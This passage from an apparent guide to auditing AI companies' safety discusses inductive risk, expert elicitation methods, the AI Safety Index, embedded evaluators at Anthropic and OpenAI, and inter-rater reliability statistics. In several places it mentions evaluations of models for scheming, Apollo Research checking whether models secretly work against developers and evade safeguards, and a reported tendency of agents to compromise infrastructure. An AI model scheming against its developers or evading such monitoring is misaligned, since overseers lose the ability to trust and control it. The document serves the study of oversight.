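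But counting a signature in a company's favour assumes that the ban is a good idea. Many people who worry about AI think so, while others believe that a ban would be unenforceable or would hand the lead to less careful developers. The item also fits its domain poorly. Information Sharing is supposed to measure openness, and a company that publishes a detailed argument against the ban has been at least as open as one whose chief executive signs the statement. Under the fifth test, the item's entry should also mention that the Future of Life Institute organised both the statement and the Index, but it doesn't.

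Supporters can fairly answer that a signature is a public commitment to restraint, which leaders may later find embarrassing to abandon. They can also say that anyone who dislikes the item can disregard it, but this is hard to do because reviewers grade whole domains and choose their own weights within them, so the item has no separate score to subtract.

The overall grade is the average of six domains, and one of them, Information Sharing, has ten items. If a reviewer weighted those items equally, the signature would make up one-sixtieth of the overall grade, and moving from an F to an A on it would add roughly 0.07 points. Anthropic would still lead OpenAI, because the gap between them is 0.38. But the change could put Alibaba Cloud, whose leaders hadn't signed, ahead of Z.ai, which scored 0.88 to Alibaba Cloud's 0.87.

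When a scorecard reports separate scores, an auditor can test how much the results depend on the weights. Ali and colleagues recalculated the bank's totals under two alternative sets of weights, one that favoured governance and another that favoured convenience for developers. All ten platforms stayed in the same tier both times, but the order within tiers changed, with Writer overtaking Microsoft under the developer weights. Ali and colleagues therefore trust the tiers but not the ranks. An auditor who publishes such a comparison discloses the value choice in the weights and shows which findings depend on it.

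### How much evidence is enough

Experts who agree on the criteria, the weights and the facts can still disagree about whether the facts are sufficient. Philosophers discuss this problem as "inductive risk", the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that the strength of evidence we should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need much stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

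A little decision theory makes the argument exact. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is unsafe. An auditor who accepts the claim "this model is safe" when it is false causes a loss $L_a$, and one who rejects the claim when it is true causes a loss $L_r$. Correct verdicts cost nothing. The expected loss from accepting is then $pL_a$, and the expected loss from rejecting is $(1-p)L_r$. Accepting is better only if

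$$pL_a < (1-p)L_r,$$

which rearranges to

$$p < \frac{L_r}{L_a + L_r}.$$

Suppose two reviewers study the same tests and both put the probability that the model is unsafe at 4%. One thinks that wrongly accepting would be 9 times as bad as wrongly rejecting, so her limit is 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, and she accepts. The other thinks it would be 99 times as bad, so his limit is 1% and he rejects. Discussing the test results further wouldn't resolve their disagreement, which is about how bad a wrong acceptance would be.

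They can also use the formula to calculate and publish the point at which the verdict changes. At 4%, it changes when wrongly accepting is 24 times as bad as wrongly rejecting. Readers don't need a precise figure for either loss, because they only have to decide whether the true ratio is above or below 24. Most would say it is far above 24 for a model that might help somebody start an epidemic.

Treating $L_r$ as zero would be a mistake, though. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. A false alarm can delay a useful product, and after several, a regulator may stop listening to the auditor. If $L_r$ were zero, the limit would also be zero, and no model could pass.

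The rule simplifies real audits in two ways. Auditors usually have a third option, to withhold a verdict and ask for more tests, and they rarely know $p$ with any precision. Navaie cites commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but warns against copying that number, because AI has no comparable record of failures from which to estimate one. He instead takes from aviation the principle that evidence should get stronger as the possible harm gets more severe and harder to reverse.

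Reporting the 4% and leaving the verdict to a regulator is often good practice, but it doesn't remove values from the expert's work. Rudner argued that someone who reports 4% has already decided that the evidence is good enough to support that figure. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to find fault with Rudner's argument, but rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments, partly by looking at the form in which they have to communicate. Auditors are in a similar position. To give a score from 0 to 4, or to find that a developer "substantially complied", they have to turn an uncertain belief into a category, and someone has to decide where that category begins.

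Values also enter before anyone estimates a probability. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) used studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, to argue that scientists should weigh the consequences of error when they choose a method, characterise their data and interpret the results. Testers characterise data when, for example, they ask a model for help with a dangerous pathogen, get an answer that is half right and have to label it harmful or harmless. They will miss more real dangers if they label such answers harmless, and raise more false alarms if they label them harmful. If a panel later reads that the model gave harmful answers to 2% of requests, that figure already reflects hundreds of these choices.

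### Whether numbers are neutral

Some auditors would conclude that they should rely on judgement as little as possible and count things instead. A count of days is the same whether the auditor admires or detests the company, and no one can guarantee that of a panel's judgement. This view has a respectable philosophical tradition behind it. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers of the 1930s and 1940s distinguished the context in which scientists discover an idea from the context in which they justify it, and held that only reason and evidence belong in the second. More recently, Brian MacGillivray has defended value-free science for risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that MacGillivray's criticisms defeat some versions of the argument from inductive risk, but reply that inquiry involves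 trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), one can calculate whether a test supports a safety claim from the harm rate, the sample size and a stated standard of evidence. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of hostile prompts. If the true rate were 1%, and the prompts were independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in 299 attempts would be just under 5%. The developer therefore needs 299 attempts without a harmful answer to support the claim with 95% confidence, and 459 for 99% confidence. A developer with 300 such attempts would meet the 95% standard but not the 99% standard. The arithmetic is neutral, but it doesn't determine which standard an auditor should require.

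Historians have reached similar conclusions. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter argues that officials and professionals often turned to numerical rules because outsiders distrusted their judgement. Rules made their decisions look impersonal and protected them from accusations of favouritism. That protection is valuable in an audit whose subject may threaten to sue, but it doesn't make the findings accurate. *Objectivity* (2007), by Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, suggests that being objective hasn't always meant leaving the expert out. Many nineteenth-century scientists tried to keep themselves out of their pictures by letting instruments record whatever was there. In the twentieth century, many came to rely on "trained judgment" because it took an experienced eye to tell a meaningful feature of an image from an equipment artefact.

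Measurement usefully removes one kind of value from an audit, the rater's liking or dislike for the company. But the choice of thresholds still depends on values, which are harder to notice there. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, set different thresholds for the harm their policies are meant to prevent. Anthropic's compliance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths in a single incident, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 500 people would be well over Anthropic's threshold for deaths and well under OpenAI's, and a more accurate death count wouldn't show which company had chosen the right threshold.

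## Choosing the experts and combining their scores

Most audits choose their experts by reputation, which is a good guide in fields where people soon find out when they are wrong. In much of AI safety, experts don't yet get that feedback, so an auditor needs other ways to decide whose scores deserve weight.

### When expertise deserves trust

The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, had studied professionals whose confident predictions turned out badly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The signs the expert can see must be reliably linked to what happens later, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An experienced nurse who senses that a premature baby has an infection meets both conditions,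 because a test soon shows whether she was right, but someone who forecasts politics ten years ahead doesn't meet either. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

The conditions apply to tasks, so an expert may be skilled at one part of an audit and not at another. Judging the design of an evaluation comes closest to meeting them. Testers know that models usually do better with more attempts and better tools, so a test that allowed one attempt with poor tools probably understates what the model can do. Feedback can arrive within days if another team reruns the test with a better set-up. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results may reveal little about behaviour outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel,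 who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results get noisier as testers move from a single model to several agents working together. An expert could therefore be good at spotting a weak test but much worse at predicting what the model will do after release.

Governance is harder to judge. Some regularities probably carry over from other industries, but feedback is slow and patchy. An expert who thinks that a safety committee could stop a launch will find out whether that's true only if a launch should be stopped and somebody later publishes the records. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid because he was infecting them by examining their tongues without washing his hands. An auditor could make a milder version of this mistake. If a regulator stops looking because a governance score is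 high, fewer problems will come to light, and the score will seem to have been right.

Nobody meets the conditions when estimating the chance of a catastrophe, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes to learn from and the models change every few months. Experts can still reason well about the subject, and their arguments may deserve attention, but an auditor has no grounds for treating a senior researcher's estimate of 10% as a skilled reading of the evidence. It's safer to ask the panel about testable steps towards a catastrophe, such as whether a skilled attacker could get past a particular filter within a month.

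### Selecting experts by test

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, which weights experts by performance, and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Before the real questions, the experts answer seed questions, to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each one, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of being below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of being above.

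These numbers divide the scale into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, or 1, 9, 9 and 1 times in 20 questions. Let $p_i$ be these expected shares, $s_i$ the shares the expert achieved, and $N$ the number of questions. The calibration score is

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a random variable with a chi-squared distribution and three degrees of freedom. Roughly, $C$ is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would get results at least this far from the expected pattern through bad luck.

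An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they help nobody. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which rewards narrow ranges:

$$I = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of the scale that interval $i$ covers, and the analyst averages $I$ over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to $C \times I$, but experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

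Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl answer 20 seed questions about percentages, such as what share of a set of hacking tasks a model completed. To keep the arithmetic simple, each gives the same three numbers for every question, the scale runs from 0 to 100, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | Low, median, high | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
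| Ana | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 52% |
| Ben | 35, 50, 65 | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Carl | 45, 50, 55 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 1.76 | 0% |

Carl sounds the most precise, but half the true answers fall outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. Ben is somewhat overconfident, but his ranges are narrow enough to earn him almost as much weight as Ana. (In real studies calibration usually dominates, because it varies far more between experts than information does.)

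The auditor then asks how likely it is that a skilled attacker could get more than a fifth of forbidden requests past a new filter. Ana says 70%, Ben 10% and Carl 1%. A plain average would be 27%, but with the performance weights it is 41%.

Colson and Cooke tested this weighting on 33 professional studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They set the weights using most of each study's seed questions and checked the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a measure combining calibration and information. This is good evidence for the method, but Cooke was testing his own model, and most of the studies were in fields where measurements are far more settled than in AI safety.

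### Seed questions for an AI safety audit

A seed question should require the same skill as the real one. Unpublished test results are the most promising source of such questions. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside groups tested GPT-5 in areas including long-running autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. An auditor could take similar unpublished results for a recent model and ask candidates to predict the success rates, or how much those rates rose when testers had another week.

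The results of safeguard tests would also work as seed questions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that, according to OpenAI, its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production ChatGPT set-up. The exact figure would have made an excellent seed question before publication, but now it would mostly test whether a candidate had read the news. The developer also holds many of the best unpublished results, and letting it choose the questions would give it some influence over who gets onto the panel.

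Governance has few suitable seed questions. An auditor could ask what share of companies published a certain policy by a certain date, but someone who guesses such figures well might still be bad at telling whether a safety team has any power. A more direct test is to give candidates a fictional case file with planted problems, such as an approval dated after the launch or a committee whose members all report to the head of sales, and count how many they find. This can screen out people who don't read the records closely, though it doesn't produce Cooke's scores. The probability of catastrophe has no seed questions, and good results on other questions are only weak evidence of skill at estimating it.

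### Score first, discuss second

If the members of an auditor's panel meet to agree on a score, the most senior or talkative member may decide it. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. Experts answer separately, a coordinator sends round an anonymous summary with reasons, and everyone answers again, usually for several rounds. In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Dalkey and Helmer asked seven specialists how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest estimate was 100 times the lowest at first and about twice the lowest by the end. Nobody knew the right answer, so the experiment could not show whether the estimates had become more accurate.

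The IDEA protocol keeps the private scores but lets experts talk. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018). For a score on the access criterion, it would go roughly like this:

1. Each expert reads the evidence alone and records a score, with the lowest and highest scores they consider plausible.
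2. A facilitator shows the panel all the scores without names.
3. The experts discuss why they differ. They share evidence and clear up different readings of the anchors, but they don't try to agree.
4. Each expert privately records a second score.
5. The facilitator combines the second scores by a rule that the audit fixed in advance.

Discussion helps when experts disagree because one of them has seen something the others missed. If six experts think the filters stayed on throughout and the seventh has found a log entry showing that they were off, simply averaging their scores would give too little weight to the most important fact available.

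Experts who see one another's scores may move closer together without learning anything. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 students answer factual questions several times and let some of them see the others' answers, but not discuss them. Those students' estimates became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole was no more accurate. An audit should therefore keep and publish the first-round scores, because only those can show how far the experts agreed independently.

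### How the AI Safety Index does it

The best-known panel in this field uses few of these methods. For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute chose seven reviewers based on their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They include machine-learning professors such as Stuart Russell and Sharon Li, governance specialists such as Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. The seven work in the United States, Canada, Britain and China. Six had served on the panel before, and none had to answer seed questions.

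The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 items in six domains. The evidence came mostly from public documents, supplemented by a 35-question survey that five companies answered. The reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. They could weigh the items as they saw fit and add written reasons. The institute then averaged their grades within each domain. The institute describes only this one round of grading, without discussion or re-scoring, and keeps the individual grades confidential.

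Equal weighting within domains, which gave the superintelligence statement one-sixtieth of the overall grade, would give items in every other domain more:

| Domain | Items | Weight of one item in the overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 1/36, or 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | 1/54, or 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 1/24, or 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 1/24, or 4.2% |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 1/24, or 4.2% |
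| Information Sharing | 10 | 1/60, or 1.7% |

An existential safety item would count two and a half times as much as an information sharing item. The item closest to the access criterion, on whether independent experts had "meaningful access" before release, would make up 1/36 of the total. The real weights could be very different. A reviewer who thought outside testing mattered most in Risk Assessment could base the whole domain score on it, while another could ignore it.

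The institute says this freedom lets experts emphasise what they consider most critical, but admits that it makes the panel less consistent. There's a decent case for confidentiality too, since a reviewer can fail a company without worrying about its reaction. But readers can't tell how many reviewers graded each domain, or whether a C means that everyone gave a C or that half gave an A and the other half an F. Publishing the number of reviewers and the highest and lowest grades for each domain would answer both questions without naming anyone.

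Letter grades also make small differences look large. The Index shows OpenAI falling from a C+ in the previous edition to a C. OpenAI scored 2.28, only 0.02 below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth, but the institute seems to round down.

### Why seven experts may be worth two

Whether 0.02 means anything depends on how much error remains after averaging. Suppose each reviewer's grade differs from the correct one by a random error with standard deviation $s$, and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation $r$. The average of $n$ grades has $n$ variance terms of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariance terms of $rs^2$, all divided by $n^2$, so its variance is

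$$\frac{s^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}.$$

If the errors are independent, $r$ is 0 and the variance is $s^2/n$, which shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. Otherwise it never falls below $rs^2$, however many experts join. Here is the standard deviation of the average for $s = 0.6$ grade points:

| Reviewers | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.2$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
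| 7 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 14 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

With a correlation of 0.5, seven reviewers are only as good as 1.75 independent ones, and doubling the panel hardly helps. These values of $s$ and $r$ are illustrative, because nobody can calculate the real ones without the individual grades.

The table applies to a single domain. Averaging six domains reduces the error further if the errors in different domains are unrelated. In the best case, with seven independent reviewers in every domain, the overall grade would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, more than four times the gap by which OpenAI missed a C+. Comparisons between companies can be more reliable than the grades, because a panel that is too strict with everyone will still rank the companies correctly. But comparing companies doesn't correct the error if the panel has been misled about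 one of them in particular.

This could easily happen on the Index, because all the reviewers read the same grading sheets. The institute can't verify what companies say about themselves, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. If a company overstates how much access it gave to testers, all seven reviewers will probably grade it too high. Agreement with another scorecard wouldn't be much reassurance either. The institute took its items for the Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, so the two could share a mistake.

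AI tools may become another source of shared errors, because panel members who use the same model to read the same records can all miss the same things. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They had six days on site and so much material that they had to use AI agents for much of the analysis. The researchers warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

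The formula also shows when discussion is worth the loss of independence. If discussion raises the correlation among seven reviewers from 0.2 to 0.5, their average improves only if each reviewer's own error falls from 0.6 to below about 0.44. Discussion might achieve that if it brings out a missing log entry, but not if the reviewers just repeat their first impressions.

An auditor can reduce shared errors by recruiting experts with different training and having them score separately, but using evidence that the company didn't select may help most.

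### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders find such evidence. Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged on 12 September to embed evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators too. This would go well beyond earlier testing. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints, saved versions of a model still in training. If testers saw only those, a developer could score at most 3 out of 4 on the version part of the access criterion, because the public got a later model.

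Anthropic acted first. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Evaluators would be able to watch training, follow release decisions, speak to staff and check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, while Accenture described the same money more loosely as investment "in AI safety". Anthropic conceded that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

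OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In the announcement, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes at length, OpenAI said that assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to what each evaluation needed. The assignments are quite narrow:

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
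|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, who may interview only staff that OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run, with a second assessment still under negotiation |
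| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. The assessors' findings could help a panel score the model's behaviour and some of the safeguards, but would help much less in scoring the organisation's conduct.

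### Who pays, and who decides what to publish

Access on this scale gives the company many ways to influence its evaluators. On the day Anthropic named Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter with minimum conditions for independence. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the conditions are that a frontier developer should not own or govern the evaluator, the two should have no other significant business together, and no payment or reward should depend on the findings.

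Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Tom's Guide reports that it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since a partnership announced in December 2025. Arthur Andersen is a famous precedent for this worry. In 2000, a year before the energy company Enron collapsed, Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that frontier companies pay into, so that no assessor depends on the company it examines. Anthropic told AFP that it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

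Non-profits meet these conditions more easily but still attract suspicion. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, but METR approved the final text.

The open letter's conditions would still let a company reward assessors indirectly, by inviting them back. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, and METR's second assessment depends on agreeing its scope with OpenAI. Neither formally depends on the current findings. But an organisation that needs a company's permission to do its most important work has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if the company doesn't pay it.

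The other main dispute is over control of publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. But it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Both companies have a legitimate worry, since someone who has seen how a model is trained could take valuable secrets to a rival. But an evaluator may need the same information to judge the risk, as one person with experience of such negotiations told Reuters.

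One proposed protection would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would help keep secrets, but it would make scores harder to compare. If different people assess Anthropic and OpenAI, a lower score for one could mean worse safety or a stricter assessor.

Critics of OpenAI's programme think its limits defeat its purpose. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that interviews matter because employees can tell outsiders what they have missed. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company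 was quietly abandoning. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI itself describes METR's assignment as less expansive than METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI answers that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate quoted by thezvi, considers METR's assignment extremely narrow but the collaborations reasonable if they are a first step. Both sides can be right about the facts, since the assessors will see far more than outsiders usually do but far less than an employee would.

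An auditor's best response is probably to divide the work between embedded assessors, who gather evidence that nobody else can get, and a separate panel, which scores it. The panel has no ties to the company and doesn't need its permission. But it will rely on reports that the company may have redacted, and a misleading redaction would push every member's score in the same direction.

Apollo's agreement contains a partial remedy. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.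 A panel that reads such a statement can record "not established" for the affected criterion, when it might otherwise have given a score without knowing that information was missing.

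## Checking whether the scores are reliable

Experts who read the same evidence can score it differently. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters give the same case the same score, beyond what chance would produce. If it is low, a developer's result depends on who sat on the panel. An auditor has to estimate reliability from the scores experts gave before any discussion.

### Agreement beyond chance

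The simplest statistic is percentage agreement. Suppose two reviewers, Dana and Omar, independently mark the same 20 items on a safety checklist as pass or fail:

| | Omar passes | Omar fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dana passes | 12 | 3 |
| Dana fails | 2 | 3 |

They agree on 15 items out of 20, or 75%. But they would agree on many items even if neither looked at the evidence, because both of them pass most things. Dana passes 15 items (75%) and Omar passes 14 (70%). If they handed out passes at random at those rates, they would both pass an item 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the time and both fail it 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of the time, which makes 60% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement they achieved, $p_o$, with this chance agreement, $p_e$:

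$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.375$$

The reviewers agreed 75% of the time, compared with the 60% expected by chance. Their agreement was therefore 15 percentage points above chance out of a possible 40, which gives a kappa of 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

The correction makes the most difference when nearly every item gets the same mark. If Dana and Omar had both passed 18 items, and each had also passed one that the other failed, they would have agreed on 90% of the list. Chance agreement would have been 90.5%, so kappa would have been slightly negative, at −0.05. That wouldn't prove they were careless, but with no item that both had failed, the checklist would have given almost no evidence that they could recognise a failure. Readers can see this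 if the auditor publishes the four counts.

Without such counts, a raw agreement percentage is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues' two scorers agreed on 75.6% of their yes-or-no judgements about the White House commitments. Kappa would be roughly 0.51 if both scorers had passed about half of the pairs, but 0.24 if both had passed 80%.

Twenty items are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for Dana and Omar's kappa runs from about −0.10 to 0.85, which covers everything from no agreement beyond chance to excellent agreement. With 200 items in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.22 to 0.53. One developer may not supply 200 items, but the reviewers could also score files from past audits.

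### Choosing the statistic

Ordinary kappa counts every difference as a full disagreement, so on a scale from 0 to 4 it treats scores of 3 and 4 as no closer than scores of 0 and 4. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more. The penalty is often the square of the gap, in which case a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

Krippendorff's alpha can also take distance into account, and it works for any number of raters. (It is a different statistic from Cronbach's alpha, which shows how far separate criteria move together.) It compares the disagreement within items, $D_o$, with the disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set, $D_e$:

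$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Dana and Omar disagree on 5 items out of 20, so $D_o$ is 0.25. Of their 40 marks, 29 are passes and 11 are fails, so two marks drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 29 × 11 / (40 × 39), or 0.41. Alpha is therefore 0.39, close to kappa.

The main advantage of alpha for an audit is that it copes with gaps. A panel has gaps whenever experts score only their own specialities, as they do for the AI Safety Index, or when one of them records "not established". (If one expert finds the evidence sufficient and another doesn't, that is a disagreement too, and the auditor should count it separately.)

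The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits scores that an auditor can treat as ordinary numbers. It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the cases:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance between cases, $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. If these are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.45, the ICC is 0.50/1.25, or 0.40, which measures absolute agreement. Leaving out $\sigma_r^2$ gives a measure of consistency, 0.53 in this example, which doesn't fall when a rater is equally strict with everyone. Consistency is enough for ranking developers if the same raters score all of them, but an auditor who has to decide whether a developer passes a fixed threshold needs absolute agreement.

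Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, a critique of how researchers evaluate AI agents, matches statistics to rating designs. The advice mostly concerns language models that act as judges, but it works for people too:

| Ratings | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Two fixed reviewers, pass or fail | Cohen's kappa |
| Two fixed reviewers, ordered scale | Weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
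| Two fixed reviewers, continuous scores | ICC for absolute agreement |
| Three or more reviewers, pass or fail, no gaps | Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for larger panels |
| Three or more reviewers, ordered scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Missing ratings, or a varying number of reviewers | Krippendorff's alpha |

The ICC also works with more than two raters. Of the 55 papers that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the share across the whole field could well be lower.

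### What averaging can and can't fix

The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much averaging improves reliability. If a single rater has reliability $\rho$, the average of $n$ raters has this reliability:

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If one rater has a reliability of 0.40, seven raters together have a reliability of 2.8/3.4, or 0.82. Three raters would reach 0.67 and fourteen would reach 0.90. An auditor can use the formula to choose the size of a panel. To reach 0.80, the auditor needs six raters if each has a reliability of 0.40, but sixteen if each has a reliability of 0.20.

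The formula assumes that the raters share no errors, but they will share one if they all believe developers that exaggerate their testers' access. Each score then combines the developer's real merit, the shared error and the rater's own error. If the variances of these parts are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the reliability of one rater comes out as 0.4, because the raters agree about the shared error as well as the merit. The formula again gives 0.82 for seven raters.

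Averaging seven scores reduces only the variance from raters' individual errors, from 0.6 to about 0.09. Real merit then accounts for 41% of the variance in the panel's scores (0.2/(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.09)), and even with a thousand raters its share would be only about 50%. Caban summarizes this as "agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion". The shared error also makes the panel seem more reliable, because without it the single-rater reliability would be 0.25 (0.2/0.8).

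Low agreement between experts is easier to interpret than high agreement. If two experts give the same developer very different scores, either at least one of them is wrong or they are answering different questions.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue that their experts were doing just that. Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models had given to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using written descriptions of the scale points. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on other examples, and they then worked independently without knowing which model had written each answer.

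These precautions didn't produce much agreement. The table shows five of the eight factors:

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
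| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

The other three factors had single-rater ICCs between 0.20 and 0.28, so all eight fell below 0.40, the range Jafari and colleagues call poor. The lowest ICC, 0.087, was for whether an answer makes clear what an AI can't do. They list this factor under quality but consider it directly relevant to safety. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 42 psychiatrists would have to rate each answer for their average score on this factor to reach a reliability of 0.80.

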